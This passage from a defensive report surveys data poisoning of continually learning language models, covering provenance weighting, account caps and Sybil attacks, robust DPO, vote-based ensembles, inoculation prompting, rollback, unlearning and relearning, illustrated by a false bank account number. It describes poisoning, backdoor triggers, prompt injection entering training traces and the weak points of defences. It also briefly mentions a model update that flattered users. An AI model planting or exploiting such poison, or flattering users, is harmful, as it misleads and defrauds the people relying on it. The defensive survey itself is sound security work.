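A provider can try to stop hostile content when the model reads it, when staff choose the training data, during training, and before release. No known method seems to do this reliably for a large language model that learns from its users. The strongest guarantees come from training many separate models and taking a vote across their outputs, which costs too much for most products. Cheaper measures usually depend on knowing who supplied each item, and attackers can open false accounts.

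### Do prompt-injection defences help?

Some defenses against prompt injection also protect the weights, because they keep harmful actions out of the traces used for training, as in *Malice in Agentland*. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested one way to make a model ignore hidden instructions. They paired an ordinary prompt with a copy containing an injected instruction, then trained the model so that its internal activity just before answering the copy matched the original model's activity on the ordinary prompt.

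Against fixed attacks, this training brought success rates close to zero on three of the five models Shah and colleagues tested. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. The attacker succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with nearly 100% without the defence. On Gemma-4-E4B, which had resisted almost all the fixed attacks, the defence failed against the trained attacker. A provider that uses this training should therefore expect fewer harmful traces, but still some.

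It would also do little about a plain false account number or a user who approves bad answers, since neither involves an injected instruction.

Limits on an agent's tools contain harm at the time of use. If an agent can't make payments, no web page can make it pay a fraudster. But the page still goes into the log and may be included in the next update. The logged trace may also include the agent's attempt to pay, and training on that could teach a later model to try again somewhere without the limit. The provider should therefore use the limit to filter training data too, by discarding traces in which the agent attempted something forbidden.

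Another group of defences marks which parts of a prompt are instructions and which are outside data. These markers are also useful when the provider selects training data, because they help show which text the user didn't write.

### Choosing what to train on

A provider can keep a *provenance* record for each item, showing which account sent it, which page or tool it came from, when it arrived, and which update used it. The record has to stay with the item through any processing. For example, SEAL rewrites passages before training on them, so each rewritten version would need the original's record. Otherwise, text from a hostile web page could enter the training set looking like the provider's own work.

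The most obvious way to use these records is to set the loss to zero on every token that came from a page, file or tool, so that training doesn't push the model to reproduce text the user didn't write. This wouldn't have been enough in Ben's case, because his assistant repeated the false account number in its answer, and the answer is a normal training target. The provider would also have to leave out answers that rely on outside text, which for a coding agent would be most of them. Excluding outside text also doesn't help when the attacker is the user, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment on test-time training.

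A milder option is to multiply the loss on each example by a number *w* between 0 and 1, with a lower *w* for sources the provider trusts less. In the toy example, about 40 poisoned examples made the false answer as likely as the true one. With *w* = 0.1, it would take about 400.

Weighting also helps when honest examples cover the same question. If a fraction *q* of the examples are poisoned and only those get the lower weight, the false answer's probability settles at

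*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

With equal numbers of honest and poisoned examples, this is 9% for *w* = 0.1, compared with 50% without weighting.

However, the provider knows least about new customers and obscure websites, and the model may have the most to learn from them. Provenance also doesn't show whether a claim is true. An honest, longtime customer might paste the fraudster's notice into a conversation, and it would then count as trusted data.

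### Limiting each account's influence

Hillel and colleagues' ratings attack used 200 poisoned items, which one user could supply. If the provider accepted at most five ratings from each account, the attacker would need 40 accounts to supply them.

The cap has to apply over a long period. At Cursor's published pace of about 144 updates a month, a limit of one rating per update would still let a single account contribute about 144 ratings in that time.

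The main weakness of a per-account cap is that one attacker can pretend to be many people, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. If accounts are free, opening 40 of them may take little more than an afternoon. If each needs a $20 subscription, they cost $800, which would deter a prankster but probably not someone who expects to steal more than that. The provider can make false accounts more expensive by applying the cap to each payment card or verified company, or by ignoring ratings from new accounts, though criminals can respond by buying or stealing old ones.

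Similarly, a cap of a few pages per website would hardly hinder the attacker in Graf and colleagues' study, who posts comments on other people's sites. Caps also discard honest data, especially from the heaviest users, whose corrections may be among the most useful.

### Training on ratings that may be false

If false ratings still get through, the provider can use a training method that limits their effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, proposes two versions of DPO for data in which an attacker has reversed up to *K* preferences, and neither version tries to identify which ones were reversed.

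Both use the simplified form of DPO from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, in which reversing a preference changes the gradient by a fixed amount. This change is the same size whichever answer the data mark as better, so the provider can calculate how much damage each pair could do even if someone has already tampered with the data.

The first version, Trim-K, removes the *K* pairs that could do the most damage. If *δ* is the largest possible change from any remaining pair and the dataset had *N* pairs, the attacker can then shift the average gradient by at most

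*Kδ* / (*N* − *K*)

Removing good data also shifts the gradient, and the paper gives a separate limit on that shift. The second version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives less weight to the most dangerous ones.

In the main experiments, the attacker reversed 30% of 160,000 preferences. The researchers measured how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the largest possible effect, Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. But this is the easiest case for the defence, because those are the pairs that Trim-K discards. When the attacker aimed at a particular behaviour, adding Trim-K to a penalty for drift reduced the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118.

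Trim-K also needs a good estimate of *K*. The guarantee fails if the estimate is too low, and the method removes more good data if it is too high. In tests with smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. A few hundred ratings from an outsider among a million would be a very small attack by this standard, so the method seems a poor fit for weights injection at present. The proof also doesn't cover full language models, and the main experiments trained a small model on 384 text features.

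### Letting many models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a much stronger guarantee. The defence splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and takes the models' most common answer. Adding a poisoned item changes only one group, so it affects at most one vote.

They assigned each item to a group by a fixed calculation on its contents. A provider could instead assign items by source, so that everything from one account goes to the same model. Suppose it does this with 101 models, and 80 vote for the right answer while 21 vote for the attacker's. Each model that the attacker changes takes one vote from the right answer and adds one to the wrong answer:

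| Models changed | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 21 |
| 29 | 51 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 51 |

The right answer wins the vote if the number of models the attack changes is less than half the gap in votes between the two answers. The gap here is 59, so the right answer survives changes to as many as 29 models, however many poisoned items the attacker supplies to each.

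False accounts also weaken this defence, but they don't defeat it immediately. If the provider assigns accounts to models at random, and one account can always change the model it reaches, an attacker would need about 47 accounts on average to change 30 of the 80 models that were voting correctly. If each model took 200 poisoned examples to change, changing 30 would take 6,000. Voting therefore makes it much harder to succeed with a small, fixed number of examples.

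According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the same guarantee covers backdoors with triggers, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without the poisoned data.

This lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column shows how many added or removed training images the vote could provably tolerate on at least half of the test images.

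| Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, but here the models became so inaccurate that the actual guarantee fell. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, a vote among 1,200 models tolerated 448 changes and was still 96% accurate.

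Later researchers improved the method. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item in several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, these methods can already come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, so there may not be much more to gain.

### Why large language models don't vote

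Voting is harder when the models generate text, because each token affects the ones that follow. The models can vote on every token, but then they all have to wait for each result before continuing. They can vote on whole phrases instead, but may split their votes among many slightly different wordings.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tried both approaches. In one experiment, they trained 500 versions of a one-billion-weight model, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a task. For the median test question, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the tool chosen. The versions' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. But on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 versions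 at once would remove the delay but need far more hardware.

The guarantees were much weaker for free text. With 20 models trained on preferences, only about the first six tokens of an answer were guaranteed against one poisoned item, and less than one token on average against nine. A more elaborate vote raised these figures to about eight tokens against one poisoned item and about one token against nine.

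Real attacks may be weaker than the worst case. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data in an attack targeting the name Tesla, having 20 models vote cut the attack's success rate on one model from 49% to 6%. A vote among a small number of models is therefore worth considering for a narrow, high-risk decision, such as whether an agent should send a payment.

For a frontier model, running 101 copies for every answer would be very expensive, and training each copy from scratch on about 1% of the data would probably make them all much worse. Adapters on a shared base model would need less storage and training compute, but the vote wouldn't protect against anything already planted in the base model.

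Voting also works against the purpose of continual learning, because it would filter out useful knowledge from a single customer along with attacks from a single customer. If one customer teaches the system something useful that nobody else knows, only one model learns it, and the other 100 can outvote it.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* leaves examples of bad behaviour in the training data but tries to stop that behaviour from spreading. The developer adds an instruction to these examples that asks for the bad behaviour, trains the model on them, and removes the instruction before release. For instance, if each example of flawed code comes with a request for flawed code, the model should learn to write such code only on request.

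This can leave its own backdoor, because the added instruction becomes a trigger. The bad behaviour can also appear in response to unrelated prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, September 2026) reports a way to narrow that trigger. The researchers set aside some clean examples, gave them varied prompts that didn't ask for the bad behaviour, and inoculated everything else. The clean examples were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training.

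They tested this on six combinations of models and behaviours, including a model with 70 billion weights that gave dangerous medical advice. In all six, the bad behaviour appeared under unrelated prompts less often than it did with ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the good behaviour that the same examples taught.

The variety of prompts mattered. Using one standard prompt for all the clean examples helped on average, but in one of the six cases it made the problem worse than ordinary inoculation did. Putting bad examples in the clean group made the unwanted behaviour much more common, whereas inoculating some good examples by mistake had little effect. A provider should therefore inoculate any example it is unsure about.

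The model still behaved badly for anyone who asked it to. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced half of the bad examples with good ones but kept the inoculation prompt, the bad behaviour under that prompt fell by roughly half.

These results concern the trigger that inoculation creates, and don't show that the method would narrow or remove a trigger planted by an attacker. The developer must also know what behaviour to ask for. It could inoculate user-approved code in case some of it was insecure, but it couldn't write a useful instruction about a false bank account it had never heard of.

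### Attacks that continue over many updates

An attacker can send a little poison into every update, so a defence that works once may still fail over time. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this as a repeated zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. In each round, an attacker alters the new data to make the model as bad as possible on everything it has met so far. The defender chooses how strongly the model should resist change. The new weights are those that minimise

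average loss on the new data + ½(*θ* − *θ*ₒₗ𝒹)ᵀ*H*(*θ* − *θ*ₒₗ𝒹)

The second term penalises movement away from the old weights, and the defender's choice of *H* sets the penalty for each direction. Whether the defender can win depends on how often the attacker acts, how large the attacker's changes are, and whether they consistently push in one direction.

| How often | Size of changes | Consistent push? | Result |
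|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of updates | Limited | Yes | No general guarantee |
| A fixed share of updates | Unlimited | Yes or no | No general guarantee |
| A fixed number of updates | Unlimited | Yes or no | Error can shrink to zero |
| A fixed share of updates | Limited | No | Error can shrink to zero |

"Unlimited" here means that the attacker's budget for each attack grows at least in proportion to the total number of updates.

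To see why in a simpler case, suppose a model learns one number by averaging the estimates from all its updates. If one update in ten is too high by 1, the average stays 0.1 too high however long the model learns. If only ten updates are ever too high by 1, the error after *T* updates is 10/*T*, which shrinks toward zero. Random errors with no consistent direction also average out, unless they keep getting larger.

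Hu and Duan prove that, for some problems, no method of this form can guarantee success, even if the honest data never change in character. This does not prove that defence is impossible, since other kinds of defence may do better. The attacker in the proof is also unusually strong, because it knows the current model and data.

The proofs of these guarantees assume a linear model with one unchanging correct answer and an attacker who can alter only the labels. The defender compares each update with the one before it and discards both if the difference is suspiciously large. For a fixed number *K* of poisoned updates, the error then shrinks in proportion to *K*²/*T*, so ten times as many poisoned updates can mean 100 times the error.

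In tests on image classifiers, Hu and Duan poisoned ten of 100 updates, and the method caught all ten. In one of the two tests, accuracy stayed steady under attack, so a provider watching only accuracy could have missed the poisoned updates. But in its full form, the method stores about 3*p*² numbers for a model with *p* weights. That would be about 10²⁰ numbers for a seven-billion-weight model, so a language model would need a cruder approximation.

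Replay helped when attacks were rare, because the old examples were clean, but it did worse than the other methods when attacks were frequent.

The table's first row covers a fraudster who puts the same false account number into a fixed share of updates. This case is hard because companies do sometimes change banks, and a false notice can look just like a real one. But the theory measures error across everything the model has learned, and one wrong account number would barely raise it. The theory is therefore more useful to a provider for understanding attacks that damage the whole model than for understanding narrow ones.

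### When one source fills an update

Many defences assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned, but one supplier might provide all the data for a small update. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the data for one update and knows nothing about the model or the other updates.

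The attack used ordinary image distortions, such as blurring. In one test, a classifier learned ten kinds of object in five updates, two at a time, and the researchers distorted every picture of one kind in the third update. Final accuracy fell from 62% to 44% on the kinds learned earlier and from 64% to 50% on those learned later. When the researchers trained a model on all the data at once, the same distortions did not reduce accuracy on the other kinds.

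However, the attacker needed nearly complete control of the affected classes. Distorting 80% of those pictures did much less damage than distorting all of them. A provider could therefore gain a lot of protection by using more data in each update and drawing it from many sources.

Pawlak and colleagues also proposed saving the model before each update, testing the updated model for unusual internal changes, and restoring the saved version if it fails. Their test caught 80% of one kind of attack and 60% of another. Its overall accuracy was 92% and 86%, but only 8% of the updates were poisoned, so approving every update would also have been right 92% of the time. Judging by these figures, the test rejected about 7% of clean updates in the first case and 12% in the second. At 144 updates a month, even the lower rate would mean discarding about ten good ones.

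### Tests and delays before release

Developers often test a model on part of the new data that they held out of training. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, this held-out data was also poisoned, and the model's accuracy on it looked reasonable. Release tests should therefore use questions from a source the attacker can't influence.

A fixed set of questions lets the provider compare every checkpoint on the same scale. But if outsiders learn the questions, they can target subjects the set doesn't cover. A second, hidden set makes this harder, especially if the provider regularly replaces some of its questions and never trains on any of them. Even so, neither set is likely to cover a subject as narrow as one small garden company.

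Both sets can also miss slow changes. If the provider accepts any update that lowers a score by no more than 0.1 percentage points, the score could fall 14 points over 144 updates without any single update failing. The provider would catch this by comparing each candidate with a trusted older checkpoint as well as the latest one, although the comparison with the older checkpoint must allow for legitimate changes.

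Someone also has to act on test results. Despite some expert testers' doubts, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Cursor's automatic tests would do little to stop an attack that leaves performance unchanged.

Delaying training gives a provider time to discover an attack. If it waits a month before training on a web page or a conversation, the garden company may have reported the false notice by then, or the provider may have closed the attacker's accounts. The provider can then use its provenance records to remove the affected items before training on them. However, the model will learn about genuine changes a month late, and some training methods don't allow the wait. Cursor's Tab, for example, has to learn from suggestions made by its current version. A provider using such a method can delay the release of the new checkpoint instead, but this slows every later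 round of learning.

In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new checkpoint to a small share of users first. This is a good way to find problems that affect many conversations, such as a sudden rise in refusals, but it is much less likely to reveal a rare one. If a product handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million asks how to pay the garden company, a trial with 1% of users would include about one such request a day. The person who asked might not discover the mistake for weeks, and by then the provider would probably have released the checkpoint to everyone. Even so, far fewer people would receive the false account number during the trial than after a full release.

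## How can a changed model be contained and repaired?

If a poisoned update gets past the provider's defences, it can affect everyone who shares the altered weights. A provider can limit how many people are affected by giving each customer a separate adapter. The most dependable repair is to restore a checkpoint from before the attack and repeat the later training without the poisoned data, but this requires good records and a nearly complete list of the poisoned items. Removing a behaviour directly from the current weights takes less work, but in tests it often failed, or the behaviour came back.

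### Who shares the altered weights?

When a model's weights are frozen, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal a secret only if the same context contains the secret, the hostile text, and a way to send data out. A careful company can make sure that no conversation has all three.

This precaution stops working if the model learns quickly from its inputs and all customers share its weights. Suppose the garden company's staff discuss an unpublished price list with their assistant, and the model learns the prices. A competitor using the same model could then ask for them without using any hostile text. Poison spreads through the shared weights too, as when Ben's assistant read the fraudster's page and Carla got the wrong account number. Each customer would therefore have to keep its secrets away from the model and trust whatever every other customer's assistant had read.

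The argument assumes that the model can learn a fact from very few examples. Most of the successful attacks on language models described above needed dozens or hundreds, so a model might not retain a price list mentioned in two conversations in any usable form. But a provider that wants its model to learn during use is trying to reduce the number of examples needed, so this risk will probably grow as continual learning improves.

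One reply is that customers can share a model without sharing what it learns, if the provider trains a separate adapter for each of them. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one layer of the model calculates

output = *Wh* + *B*(*Ah*)

where *h* is the layer's input, *W* holds the shared weights, and *A* and *B* are two small tables of numbers that belong to one customer. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *A* and *B* might contain 131,000 between them, which is less than 1% as many. The server can calculate *Wh* for many customers' requests together and then add each customer's own small term. This keeps most of the savings from serving everyone with one model, which a provider would lose if it gave each customer a full copy.

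Private adapters would protect Carla, but not Ben or anyone else at his company. They could also make Ben's assistant easier to poison. Suppose 20 customers each supply ten examples about paying the garden company, and only Ben's ten are poisoned. In a shared model, 5% of the examples on this question are poisoned, so by the rule from the toy example, the probability of the false answer settles at about 5%. In Ben's adapter, there are no correct examples to lower the probability, so it keeps rising each time the provider trains on the poisoned ones.

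Separate adapters also prevent customers from learning from each other, so if one customer corrects a mistake, the other 19 will still run into it. Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) try to remove a similar barrier between tasks in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*. They point out that ordinary adapters cannot combine knowledge from different tasks without replaying old data or keeping several adapters. Their method continually updates one set of directions shared by all tasks. A provider that used this method across customers would regain some of the shared learning, but one customer's poison could again reach the others.

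### Keeping new lessons in text

A provider can also reduce how much the weights need to change. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, divide learning between the model's weights, which change slowly, and a set of written prompts, which change quickly. Their method alternates between two stages:

1. A separate language model with frozen weights reads the main model's attempts at a task, including its errors and tool calls, and proposes better prompts. The system keeps four or eight that work well on different problems.
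2. The main model attempts more problems using these prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights over six steps. The cycle then starts again.

On most tasks, the researchers used Qwen3-8B. Their method matched the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in between a third and about 70% as many steps. It also reduced drift from the original model by up to 70% at the same score. They measured drift by the KL divergence, which is the average of

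log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

over the new model's own output. Models trained this way were also better at learning a second task afterwards.

Tiwari and colleagues designed the method to reduce forgetting and keep the model able to learn, and didn't test it against attacks. Low average drift doesn't rule out a narrow backdoor. An attack could make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain, but only on one prompt in a million. The natural logarithm of that millionfold increase in probability is about 14, so the prompt would add only 0.000014 to the average.

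Prompts help with repair because staff can read and delete them. How much of the learning they could undo this way depends on the task. On a test of checking claims against several documents, the model scored 21.2% with both the new weights and the new prompts, 11.6% with only the new weights, and 10.6% with only the new prompts. In mathematics, almost all the improvement came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the starting model being weak at following instructions.

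An attacker could also exploit the prompts. The language model that writes them reads the output of tools, some of which an outsider may control. The main model then trains on answers it wrote with those prompts in its context, so a hostile prompt might affect the weights before anyone deleted it.

### Thirty days and 144 checkpoints

Suppose a provider updates its model every five hours, and Carla reports the false account number 30 days after the last checkpoint known to be clean. All 144 checkpoints made since then are suspect. The provider could restore the clean one, but the model would lose a month of learning, including any safety fixes.

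Testing the saved checkpoints with Carla's question would show roughly when the answer changed, but the poisoning may have started earlier. In the toy example, ten poisoned examples raise the chance of the false answer to only 11%, so a few test questions could easily fail to produce it.

A log of which items went into each update gives a safer boundary. Suppose the provider searches its training data for the account number and finds it first in update 97, and again in updates 101, 110 and 131. Checkpoints 1 to 96 came before any of this data, so only 48 are still suspect. The provider can restore checkpoint 96 and lose 10 days of learning instead of 30.

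This works only if the provider still has checkpoint 96. At two bytes per weight, 144 checkpoints take up about 2 terabytes for a seven-billion-weight model and about 290 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. A provider could save space by keeping only one checkpoint a day, but would then have to roll back as much as 20 hours further.

### Repeating the training without the poison

To recover the ten days, the provider can repeat updates 97 to 144 without the poisoned items. Only four of those updates contained the account number, but all 48 have to run again because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

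Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, showed that a provider can exactly remove the effect of chosen training examples, at least on a small scale. His system logs which examples went into each small batch, their order, the random seed, and the step size. To remove some examples, it returns to a checkpoint from before the first of them and repeats the training, replacing each removed example with a blank that has no effect on the weights. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate run of the same procedure in every number. The log was 0.02% to 0.2% the size of one checkpoint. But the system has to keep this log during the original training, and he tested it only on single graphics processors.

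It doesn't make repair cheap. If *m* poisoned items are scattered at random through a period of training, they divide it into *m* + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the provider has to repeat all but the first. The expected share to repeat is therefore

*m* / (*m* + 1)

That is half the training for one item, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 200. If an attacker spread 200 false ratings at random over the 30 days, the first would arrive after about three and a half hours on average, so the provider would have to repeat nearly the whole month of training. If the attacker sent them all on the last day, the provider would have to repeat only that day's training.

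Repeating the training is also harder when the model learns from rewards. Cursor's Tab, for instance, couldn't learn from the saved suggestions, because they came from checkpoints that the provider is now throwing away. The provider might have to show users new suggestions and collect their responses, which would take as long as it did the first time.

The biggest problem is poisoned data that the provider doesn't find. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that usually only part of it can be identified, and that the rest can teach the retrained model the same trigger. In tests on image classifiers, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that manipulating 1% of the data caused damage that retraining failed to remove, even after the researchers had identified and removed 80% of the manipulated items.

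This is expected if an attack needs a fixed number of examples. If an attacker supplied *P* poisoned items and the provider finds a fraction *γ* of them, (1 − *γ*)*P* remain. If the provider finds 80% of 1,000 poisoned ratings, 200 are left, as many as Hillel and colleagues used in their main experiment. With 5,000 poisoned ratings, the provider would have to find 96% to get down to 200.

Some of the remaining poisoned examples may come from the model itself. Carla's conversation contains the false account number, and so does every other conversation in which the model gave it. If the provider saved any of these conversations for training, they are poisoned examples too, even though the fraudster took no part in them.

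### Unlearning the behaviour

*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the effect of certain training data without repeating the training. The simplest method reverses the sign of the training step, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the bad examples. In the toy example, about 40 reversed steps would undo 40 poisoned ones. But the method has no built-in stopping point, and another 30 steps would push the chance of the false answer from its original 4.7% to about 0.3%. That would be harmless for a false account number, but in a real model each step also disturbs other answers, so the provider has to judge when to stop.

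Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned item, which is more than a real provider could expect to have. No method could undo every type of attack tested, and the researchers concluded that these methods were not yet "ready for prime time". *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) suggests that poisoning is hard to undo because a model can stop repeating the poisoned text while keeping the behaviour that the text was designed to teach.

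Unlearning has worked better in some tests. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) studied text-summarising models that had started copying sentences instead of rephrasing them after being poisoned. Reversed training steps largely corrected this in minutes, while retraining took hours. But the poison made up 10% of the data and changed the models' general style, so it was easy to see whether the repair was working. It would be much harder to check whether a backdoor with a rare trigger had been removed.

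A saved checkpoint can help here too. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint *θ*₀ from before the bad data arrived and train it on only that data to get *θ*₁. The difference between the two is an estimate of what the bad data did, and they subtract it from the current model:

repaired weights = current weights − *α*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀)

The number *α* controls how much to subtract. Unlike restoring the old checkpoint, this should keep most of what the model has learned since.

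Rezaei and colleagues tested this repair on Llama 3.1 8B after training it on false information about well-known people and things. The training had reduced its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%, and the repair raised it to 64.0%. The best of five other methods reached only 49.2%, and the worst reduced accuracy to 26.1%. With another model, using a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier still recovered two thirds of the loss, so the provider may not need one from just before the attack. The researchers also recommend keeping an index of when each piece of information appears in training.

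This is probably the most promising kind of unlearning for removing a false account number, as long as the provider has found the poisoned items. The tests covered facts and the contents of books, so they provide little evidence about hidden triggers.

### When the behaviour comes back

Even successful unlearning may not last. Łucki and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that training on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous knowledge that a leading method had supposedly removed from models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that harmless training can restore forgotten content. Ideally, this wouldn't happen in a model retrained without that content. According to *KUDA* (2026), compressing a model to lower precision can also restore what it had forgotten, and providers often compress models to make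 them cheaper to run.

This is a serious weakness for a model that keeps learning, because the provider will train it again within hours. A behaviour that was absent just after the repair could return a few updates later without any new attack, so the provider would have to repeat its tests after every update. A model retrained from a clean checkpoint has no hidden behaviour that could return, as long as no poison remained in the data.

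Recently learned poison may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from a model's initial training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, in which retraining models on some of the removed facts brought back more than 88% of the rest. Those facts came from initial training. The same test could not recover random birthdays that the researchers had taught a model afterwards. A fraudster's account number is more like a random birthday, but one dataset is weak evidence. Newer methods haven't settled the question either, since *BLADE* (August 2026) reported that its own method and a recent rival both became less effective when researchers retrained the repaired models on the forgotten material.

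### Training over the problem

The provider can also leave the poisoned weights in place and add correct examples. This requires no old checkpoints or logs, and the model keeps everything else it has learned. It might work well for Carla's question. About 220 correct examples undid the attack in the toy example, and the provider could write that many in an afternoon.

Guo and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive training on clean data, so such training is a poor way to deal with an unknown trigger. Once the provider knows the trigger, it can train the model to respond normally when the trigger is present. But the provider can't be sure that this was the only trigger or that slight variations of it no longer work.

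All these repairs take time, so the provider should first limit the damage. It could block any answer that contains the fraudster's account number, or put the correct number in the model's context. Neither measure changes the weights, and both could be in place within minutes.

### Repairing a prompt injection

Anna's model doesn't need repair. The provider blocks the fraudster's page and deletes any notes that her assistant saved from it. The remaining work is to reverse what happened while the text was in the context. Anna can ask her bank to recall the payment, and a company whose agent leaked a password can change it. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger.

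After a weights injection, the provider has to repair the model and also deal with the consequences, which probably affect more people than those of a prompt injection. Everyone who asked about paying the garden company during those ten days may have received the false number. The provider can find them by searching the model's answers for that number. If the attack had instead taught the model to write insecure code, there might be no single phrase to search for. The flawed programs would stay in customers' products after the provider restored a clean checkpoint, and if the provider later trained the model on that code, it could learn the flaw again.
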